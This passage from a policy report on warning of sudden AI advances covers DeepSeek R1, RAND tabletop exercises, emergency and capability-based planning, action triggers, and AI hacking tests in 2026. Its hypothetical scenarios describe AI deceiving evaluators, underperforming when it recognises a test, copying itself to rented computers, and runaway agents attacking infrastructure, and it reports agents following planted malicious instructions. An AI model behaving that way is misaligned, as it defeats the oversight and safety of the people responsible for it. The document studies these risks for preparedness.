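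R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in preview in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers started from V3's base model and set it problems in mathematics and coding whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced the ones that scored better than the rest. This first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers added several thousand readable examples at the start, about 800,000 more later on, and further rounds of trial-and-error training.

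| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition (% correct) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science (% correct) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 759 | 717 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs (% solved) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
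| SimpleQA, obscure facts (% correct) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming but did much worse on tests of factual knowledge. DeepSeek chose the tests, and it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. Some independent support came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for writing style. In December, however, OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor to o1.

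### What the $5.6 million left out

V3 became famous for its reported training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though this covers far more than one model and depends on a chip count that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

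DeepSeek did not disclose what R1 had cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The reported cost was $294,000, for 147,000 chip hours. That figure excludes the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains, although a subheading in the article says the company made R1 for $300,000. With the base model included, R1 took about 2.93 million chip hours, or $5.9 million at the same rental rate, of which the $294,000 is 5 per cent.

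Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had hidden the real amount of computing, but the figures are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Over the 2.664 million chip hours of the main training run, this comes to about 340 trillion calculations per second per chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at the usual precision, which well-run training often achieves. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with its own formulas, which predict about 2.5 million chip hours.

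The total is also only a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, so a government relying on that threshold would have received no warning.

### The reaction

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday 27 January. The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, the largest one-day fall in any company's value in American history. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3 per cent. By then, DeepSeek's chatbot had reached the top of Apple's download chart, according to Cebu Daily News' *China’s DeepSeek AI a ‘wake-up call’ for US*.

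Trump told House Republicans the same day that the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He added that it could be "very much a positive development" because companies might spend less to get the same result (The Hill, *Trump*). Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek appeared to have blindsided both the administration and investors.

Many investors had wrongly predicted that companies would need fewer Nvidia chips if good models were so cheap. Nvidia recovered the loss within months, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month when the panic began. People were reacting to R1 and the popularity of the app, and many were hearing about DeepSeek for the first time.

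### What anyone could have seen coming

| Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| By 2022 | High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, before the United States restricted their sale to China |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek published the mixture-of-experts design that it later used in V3 |
| February 2024 | It published the method of comparing answers within a group that it later used to train R1 |
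| May 2024 | It released V2, a smaller model that combined the expert design with a way of saving memory |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, told a Chinese interviewer that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money |
| 20 November 2024 | It released a preview of R1 and claimed results close to those of OpenAI's o1 preview |
| December 2024 | It published V3 with its training cost, and said that V3 had learned from a model in the "R1 series" |

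Almost every ingredient was public, and the November preview clearly showed that a reasoning model was coming. In mid-December Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, said on American television that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in six months. He named DeepSeek as an example.

Officials had been more confident. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the chip controls, told a defence conference that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. She was talking about AI and chip design together, so her estimate for AI alone is unclear. By June 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China might be only three to six months behind.

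None of this shows what the intelligence agencies told leaders about DeepSeek. They may have warned them in detail or not at all. No agency has published a postmortem, and nobody outside the government can judge warnings that remain classified.

### Was it a lack of contact, or of imagination?

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise partly on officials talking too rarely with researchers in universities and industry. They write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, because China's progress was visible in papers, patents and commercial activity. In its summary of their paper, the Hoover Institution says that R1 itself was "visible for months".

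This is right about the method but too strong about the result. Before December, nobody outside DeepSeek knew how well V3 would perform or what it had cost. Some experts were also surprised. Agence France-Presse reported that the app had stunned "industry insiders and analysts", and Schmidt, who was better informed than most, had himself been surprised a month earlier. To support their claim about researchers, Langan Riekhof and Lin cite a discussion among Stanford faculty, a small and well-informed sample.

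They also do not measure how much contact there was. Some later evidence supports them. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's own documents showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Reuters). If so, engineers at an American company knew a good deal about DeepSeek's methods while officials were still talking about a lead of years.

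The change of president offers a simpler explanation, which Langan Riekhof and Lin do not consider. Trump's team had been in office for seven days when the market fell. Officials who had spent years on chip controls had just left, and many of their successors had not arrived. A handover like this can disrupt communication between analysts and leaders even where it had been good.

Their second explanation is a failure of imagination. China watchers, they argue, assumed that more advanced hardware was always the answer and did not expect engineers to design software around the weaknesses of the chips they had. DeepSeek did this with V3. The first American controls, in October 2022, limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower connections but nearly the same computing speed as its best chip. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work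 so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

But the H800 was still a capable chip. An analyst who knew its computing speed, and knew that Nvidia had sold it legally in China for about seven months in 2023, could see without imagining a clever workaround that a Chinese company could train a strong model. The software made V3 cheaper, but a gap in the rules had let DeepSeek buy the hardware.

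As a remedy, Langan Riekhof and Lin propose having scientists and engineers build prototypes under a rival's constraints to see how far they can get. This would have suited the DeepSeek case, and a team with a few hundred H800s and DeepSeek's papers could have tried it in the summer of 2024.

### Was the model simply on trend?

Other commentators thought people were wrong to be surprised. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument most fully in an essay at the end of January 2025. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, matching a $20 million model a year later would cost $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was nine to twelve months older than V3. But Amodei thought V3 was slightly worse than Sonnet, and about as good as American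 models seven to ten months older.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted tighter chip controls, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But the independent evidence supports his main point. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3's design follows the known relation between computing and model size. Prices of American models also kept falling. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost on average.

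Even if V3's cost was expected, the company that achieved it could still be a surprise. If DeepSeek was less than a year behind the American curve, then Raimondo's estimate of a couple of years' American lead was wrong for AI, and officials who had relied on it had good reason to be surprised. The argument shows that the market misread V3's price, but it does little to support Washington's view of China.

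OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had taken a different shortcut by training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though V3's training data came from the web and would have included some AI-generated text. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying.

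### Were the chip controls working slowly?

Defenders of the controls replied that R1 was little evidence of whether they worked. DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which the United States did not ban from sale to China until October 2023, and its older A100s predated the controls. Chips last for years, so a ban in 2023 could hardly have stopped a model in 2024. The defenders expected the controls to hurt later, when American companies moved to newer chips and Chinese companies could not.

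This can be tested against later models. DeepSeek should have fallen further behind if the controls worked with a delay, or caught up if clever software had made them pointless. By spring 2026 neither had clearly happened. R1 had come out about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. When DeepSeek released V4, it put its own lag at three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief, while Epoch AI's broader estimate was about seven months.

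There are signs that a shortage of chips did hurt DeepSeek. It took about 16 months to follow V3 with V4, and in December 2025 its researchers attributed gaps in an intermediate model's knowledge to having used less computing power than leading closed models. However, the House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips. If so, the controls were leaking, which is a different problem from a delay. But "restricted" can cover both H800s bought legally before the ban and chips smuggled in after it.

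The controls also changed several times, so the steady lag cannot show what a consistent policy would have done. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says China has models it does not publish, so the true lag could be smaller or larger than public models suggest.

### What Washington did next

The first responses treated DeepSeek as a security risk. The House committee reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek's app fed data on American users to Chinese intelligence. Congress's annual defence act later banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. These steps protect government data but would not help anyone notice another advance like R1.

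The government first tightened its controls on chip exports, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required licences to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and this in effect stopped the sales. In May it withdrew a Biden rule on exports of AI chips to most of the world. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. R1 had discredited an old assumption, but officials had not agreed on a new one. Those who thought R1 proved that controls were too loose could support the April restriction, and those who thought controls only pushed China to innovate could support the later changes.

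The provisions most relevant to warning came in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It called for:

- the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices to collect and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects;
- the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI;
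- CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for hidden security weaknesses in rivals' AI systems.

CAISI published an early result in September. It had tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones and found that the best American model did better on almost every test, with the largest leads in software engineering and cyber security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The report gave leaders a government measurement of a Chinese model, which they had lacked in January, but it came eight months after R1.

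The intelligence provision is meant to give earlier notice, but it names five bodies and puts none of them in charge. It also sets no deadline and does not specify which official must receive a warning. Before India's 1974 nuclear test, each office assumed that another was looking for the evidence.

### Grading the surprise

On Ikani's analytical dimension, outside specialists did fairly well and public officials did badly. Specialists had identified DeepSeek as a serious laboratory by the autumn of 2024, although few predicted how good V3 would be. The lag was less than a year, so a public estimate of a couple of years was a significant failure if it reflected what analysts believed.

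The process looks worse, because the evidence was in English-language papers that anyone could download, yet it apparently did not reach the people who would have to explain R1 to the president. On the public record, this is also a significant failure, and the presidential handover probably made it worse. If there was a classified briefing on DeepSeek in December 2024, it could change either grade.

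The political dimension is the hardest to grade, because there is no public sign that a leader dismissed a good warning, and it is unclear what a leader could usefully have done by then. DeepSeek already had its H800s, and an earlier ban on the H20 would not have stopped it from training V3 or R1. This makes the case mainly a warning failure. Officials missed only one measure they could easily have taken, which was to tell the public in December that a strong Chinese reasoning model was coming, much as Rusk had announced China's 1964 nuclear test in advance.

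Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits the public's reaction, since both events came as a shock even though specialists had seen them coming and the rival had announced its plans. It fits the achievement less well, because Sputnik was the first satellite, while R1 came after o1 and did not clearly surpass it. The United States created ARPA and NASA within a year of Sputnik, but after R1 it mostly gave new tasks to existing offices. Trump had announced the period's largest American AI project, a privately funded $500 billion plan for data centres, a few days before the market fell. R1 was also easier to check, since anyone who doubted it could download and test it. Americans in 1957 could only listen to Sputnik's radio signal.

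## 2025 and 2026: rehearsing the response to a sudden AI advance

Two months after the shock over DeepSeek, Mitre (2025) put a hypothetical crisis to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation that rehearses such crises with officials and analysts. Its exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, and the advances that might lead to it. RAND's researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because its effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They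 want to learn beforehand what officials would need in a crisis.

### Inside RAND's exercises

In a "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert uses invented intelligence reports and public information to brief the participants on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants then recommend a response to the president. Next, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with different people. Notetakers record which judgements the decisions depended on, and what capabilities and plans the participants wished they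 had.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because its model had passed a performance threshold that the company said amounted to AGI.

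Participants stressed that the government needed its own understanding of advanced AI at home and abroad, and an established way of working with AI companies. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what was at stake. Some thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage, and wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about AI's danger to humanity, and would have given up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with Beijing.

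The participants in Two Moonshots also could not tell whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic or whether the American company's claim was true. They knew what Beijing intended but not whether it was possible, whereas in most of the nuclear cases American agencies understood a country's capabilities better than its intentions. Better intelligence on China would have resolved only part of the participants' disagreement, because they also differed about what AGI would do for the country that had it.

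*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the same series, covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

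In all four runs, the participants argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for military moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. They would have needed China's immediate help to lock down networks if the attackers were runaway AI agents. They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

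The participants did not know which systems the government could shut down, which infrastructure was most at risk, or what their emergency measures would do to the economy. They doubted the government could order a targeted shutdown without help from the companies that make and run the machines. In every run they wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, for discussing runaway AI. In the two runs where the public's role came up, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

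RAND has used the format for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, China gains a sudden lead in AI for cyber operations. RAND published its report on that scenario in March 2026.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safety constraints, and the officials lost the influence they had had over FlowGPT. The response window, as described above for real models, had closed. One of the main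 questions in all three sessions was when a rising number of AI cyberattacks stops being a routine problem and becomes a national crisis.

### What a two-hour crisis can test

The exercises start after the hardest parts of warning are over, because the expert's briefing has reached the right people and they have all set aside two hours to discuss it. Kissinger left the 1972 study of an Indian nuclear test on his desk, but a participant in a RAND exercise cannot do the same with the briefing. The exercises can therefore show how people choose between responses, but they provide little evidence about whether a busy president would take the warning seriously.

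The participants were volunteers, and many were not officials. Of the 50 people in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was made up entirely of officials, while another had only one among its 12 members. Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' judgements from the analysts', so readers cannot tell whether government experience affected them. RAND also looked for people who already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and such people are probably more receptive to these warnings than the average cabinet member.

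The participants' decisions could not put their careers or budgets at risk or start a war. They could ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without saying what they would cut to pay for them. Real leaders might be much more reluctant to shut down a port or accuse China.

The organisers' scenarios also influenced the findings. Participants in Robot Insurgency cared a great deal about identifying the attacker, but the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked them to consider who it was. The organisers say they chose to emphasise loss of control over AI. Several of the centre's donors are known for their concern about AI risks, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

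CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one way to make the opponent less dependent on a script. The Washington research institute ran an exercise set in 2027 in which a bipartisan group played the US government and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Such an opponent can react to moves the organisers did not foresee, although an agent trained on past operations may be poor at devising new ones.

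Despite these limits, the exercises are good at exposing missing preparations. If experienced participants cannot say who would order a shutdown, officials can look for the answer before a crisis. As a stronger test, Smith and colleagues propose giving participants in later runs one of the capabilities they asked for and seeing whether it helps.

### Plans for particular emergencies

A government can also examine its readiness on paper. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, chose three threats to the United States:

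- a developer loses control of a model that is speeding up AI research;
- a foreign actor steals the parameters of a powerful model;
- users get round the safeguards of a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

For each threat, they wrote a plausible story, then asked how the federal government could detect and respond to the threat and what the government lacked.

In the story about loss of control, a company's earlier model made its research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times as fast. Tests show that the new model can tell when people are evaluating it and will soon be able to deceive them reliably. The company still uses it internally because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to tell. Officials have heard of the danger but rank it below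 competition with China and misuse of AI, and nobody with the power to act receives the evidence in a form they would take seriously.

Wasil and colleagues found that the government had serious gaps in its ability to detect such threats and had not clearly divided responsibility for them among its agencies. The National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks. The researchers recommended regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also proposed a new emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. Under their proposals, the government would write plans for specific threats and practise them in regular drills.

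These proposals would mainly repair the communication step, as would the coordinator that other researchers proposed the same year. Two years later, experts, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were still urging governments to hold war games and maintain emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress so much that normal policymaking would not keep up, so governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears.

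Detailed plans let officials check that each step has an owner, but they depend on planners having imagined roughly the right emergency. A plan for the theft of a model's parameters might assume that the thief is a government that can be deterred. That plan would be much less useful if the thief published the parameters.

### Preparing without ranking the dangers

Officials usually rank threats by likelihood and damage, then prepare for those at the top. Capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use, starts instead with what a government must be able to do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied this method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They object that ranking requires probabilities nobody can estimate well, and that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

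Their method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each kind, they vary three features, each with two settings. A cyber crisis, for example, may be deliberate or accidental, the capability involved may be widely available or held by a few, and either people or AI systems may take the decisive action. This gives up to eight scenarios per kind, and the library contains 28 in all. The researchers select scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, but when several fit the same combination, they choose the most severe.

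Next they list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment". For every scenario they ask whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and harmful side effects from one to three. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. To stop the model, a government would need someone to detect the copying, an agency in charge, and the legal power to make the computers' owner shut them down. The government can identify these needs without knowing how likely the model is to copy itself.

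The scores do not produce a single ranking. A government chooses a rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It meets a need, and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects |
| Decisive-only | It scores 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects |
| Load-bearing | It scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and nothing can replace it |
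| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32 per cent. Coordination is useful in almost any crisis but seldom ends one by itself. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. If that is right, a government that builds only half the set may gain very little.

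These results are tentative, because the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice. The researchers also cannot entirely avoid the question of likelihood. Without weights, a crisis that might happen next year counts the same as one that may be almost impossible, so the results depend on how many scenarios of each kind are included. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a set of 15 American national planning scenarios of which 12 concerned terrorism. They argue that declaring the set of features lets critics see the bias.

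Their most practical advice is that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check which laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. These steps are cheap, and the case for them does not depend on the exact scores. But the method only identifies what a government should be able to do, not when officials should act.

### Triggers fixed in advance

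Officials can answer that question with a trigger, an action threshold that links an observation to a response. They agree on it before the event, while they have time to argue about it.

Which observation to use depends on what the response is meant to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of existing forecasts, drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers. It distinguishes three stages of an AI advance.

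| Stage | What has happened | Policy that should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that made it | Security and safety measures |
| Deployment | People use the ability in common products or at work | No separate group of policies |
| Social effect | Productivity, jobs or national security have changed measurably | Help for workers, such as retraining |

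A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security officials need to act before any public release. Labour officials can wait to see whether jobs disappear, provided they have already built programmes they can expand. Sarma and colleagues would keep funding research and training throughout, regardless of the forecasts.

They also warn against triggering a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have specified in advance. The review instead recommends triggers for reassessment, whereas Wasil and colleagues suggest triggers that activate emergency plans. A government can combine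 the two by making cheap, reversible steps automatic and requiring a decision on the rest.

An invented American trigger for hacking ability could work like this:

1. CAISI tests a model on a simulated company network, with its safeguards off. The trigger is a complete break-in on at least 15 of 50 attempts.
2. CAISI's director tells the national cyber director, a White House official, within 24 hours.
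3. The federal cyber security agency immediately warns hospitals, utilities and software makers, and asks them to bring forward urgent repairs.
4. Within seven days, the national cyber director advises the president whether to seek a delay or limits on the model's release, and records the reasons and any dissent.

More attempts make the result depend less on luck. If the trigger is three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would reach it in 32 per cent of tests, and a model with a true rate of 40 per cent would fall short of it in 17 per cent. If the trigger is 15 successes in 50 attempts, these errors fall to about 6 and 5 per cent. AISI estimated that its most expensive runs cost $85 each, and at that price 50 attempts would cost about $4,250.

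Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, but this definition is ambiguous, and more attempts cannot fix that. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that support different conclusions. By May 2026 AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code, but in August they completed only 26 per cent of its research and development work with just high-level human supervision. Officials could cite the first figure to justify acting or the second to justify waiting. The hacking trigger has a similar weakness, because breaking into a network without active defenders may not show that an AI system could break into a well-guarded bank.

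A developer could also distort the result by submitting a weaker version of its model or withholding software that makes it more effective. The version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned to score highly on a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. A company facing a danger threshold would want a low score instead. The model itself may also perform worse if it recognises the test, as Wasil and colleagues imagine. CAISI would need to choose the version it tests and repeat the test after release.

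Even a clear and honest result may reach someone who cannot act on it. CAISI has no power to stop a release, and the national cyber director in the example can only advise. The cyber security agency can warn a private hospital but cannot make it install a fix. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds published by AI developers commit only the developers, and leave open who in government would verify a result or compel a response. Before adopting a trigger, officials should check that each named person has the legal power, staff and money for the step assigned to them. A drill would expose some of these gaps, while others would need new legislation to close them.

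### Making leaders answer for inaction

Even with triggers and plans in place, leaders can ignore advice. Langan Riekhof and Lin's Hoover Institution paper therefore proposes a policy devil's advocate to challenge policymakers' assumptions. David Jeremiah recommended something similar for analysts after India's 1998 nuclear tests. Challenging policymakers rather than analysts matters when the estimate is good but the policy built on it is not, or when leaders have accepted a warning but are not acting on it.

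An official paid to disagree is easy to dismiss for that reason. One who always calls for action would add to the false alarms, and one who depends on leaders for access may learn to raise only objections they are comfortable with. The role would probably work best if it had a narrow task, such as writing down what the government would do if its main assumption proved wrong, and if it required a written reply. Before India's 1998 tests, this exercise might have exposed the lack of a plan for the days afterwards.

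Langan Riekhof and Lin also want postmortems to examine policymakers as well as analysts. The American commission on Iraq's weapons could not examine policymakers. A Senate committee later did, but it divided largely along party lines. An inquiry into leaders therefore needs members whom both parties trust, and access to records of what the leaders knew and the options they considered. The written reasons in the hacking example would provide such a record, though officials who expect an inquiry may put less in writing.

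Investigators should also review alarms that came to nothing, because an inquiry that punishes only inaction encourages officials to respond to everything.

### The case against preparing too much

The simplest argument for preparation is that being caught unprepared does more harm than preparing for an emergency that never happens. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument, but note that it can justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined disaster is large enough. Money spent on a speculative emergency cannot go to present problems. Badly designed rules can burden small companies more than large ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear.

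The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A RAND exercise takes two hours of a dozen people's time, and naming a lead agency costs little. Separate backup systems for banks, food and hospitals would be very expensive, and officials should be able to show that these systems would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, flood or power failure.

False alarms are a harder problem. Hospitals that are told every month to make urgent repairs will eventually stop treating them as urgent, but raising the threshold for warnings leaves hospitals less time when the danger is real. Officials can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving each warning an expiry date and publishing what it led to.

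A well-rehearsed plan can also make officials slower to notice that they face a different crisis. Britain had prepared for influenza, and its plans did not suit COVID-19. In Robot Insurgency, a government that had practised only for a Chinese attack might have spent the first week moving forces towards Taiwan, even though it would soon need Beijing's help to contain the AI agents.

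## 2026: a jump in AI hacking ability and the government response

Unlike RAND's players, who had two hours to deal with an invented crisis, the American and British governments had to deal with a real advance in 2026, over several months and alongside their other work. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected security researchers and organisations early access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The programme later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

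The timeline separates the warnings and notices that testers, legislators and agencies gave from the decisions that governments and companies made.

| Date | Warning or notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 8 months | |
| February 2026 | AISI cuts the estimate to 4.7 months, but only internally | |
| April | AISI reports that Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on a company network | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners |
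| 13 May | AISI publishes the February estimate and stronger results | |
| 21 May | | President Trump postpones an order on testing AI models |
| 2 June | | Trump signs a narrower, voluntary version |
| 3 and 4 June | Two senators tell the Treasury secretary that banks are exposed | |
| 11 June | Senator Mark Warner describes a test on classified systems | |
| 12 June | | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
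| 22 June | Cyber security agencies of five countries issue a joint statement | |
| 26 June | | The government partly lifts the ban; OpenAI lets officials vet customers for GPT-5.6 |
| August | | The White House finishes its voluntary testing framework |
| 10 September | The Australian government receives notice of a breach of Medicare | |
| 29 September | | AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
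| 4 October | | Trump puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of AI policy |

### What the testers measured

Britain's AISI measures hacking ability partly by "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. On AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

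AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives two estimates of how quickly time horizons double. In November 2025 the institute's estimate was eight months. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024. At the slower rate, the tasks AI can complete become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the faster rate nearly six times.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped the text it could process at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. The longest task in the set was only 12 hours, so the tests could not measure how far ahead the models were. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated break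 or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a solver breaks into a small system to find hidden data. It also became the first model to finish the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, AISI had a newer version of the model, which finished that attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

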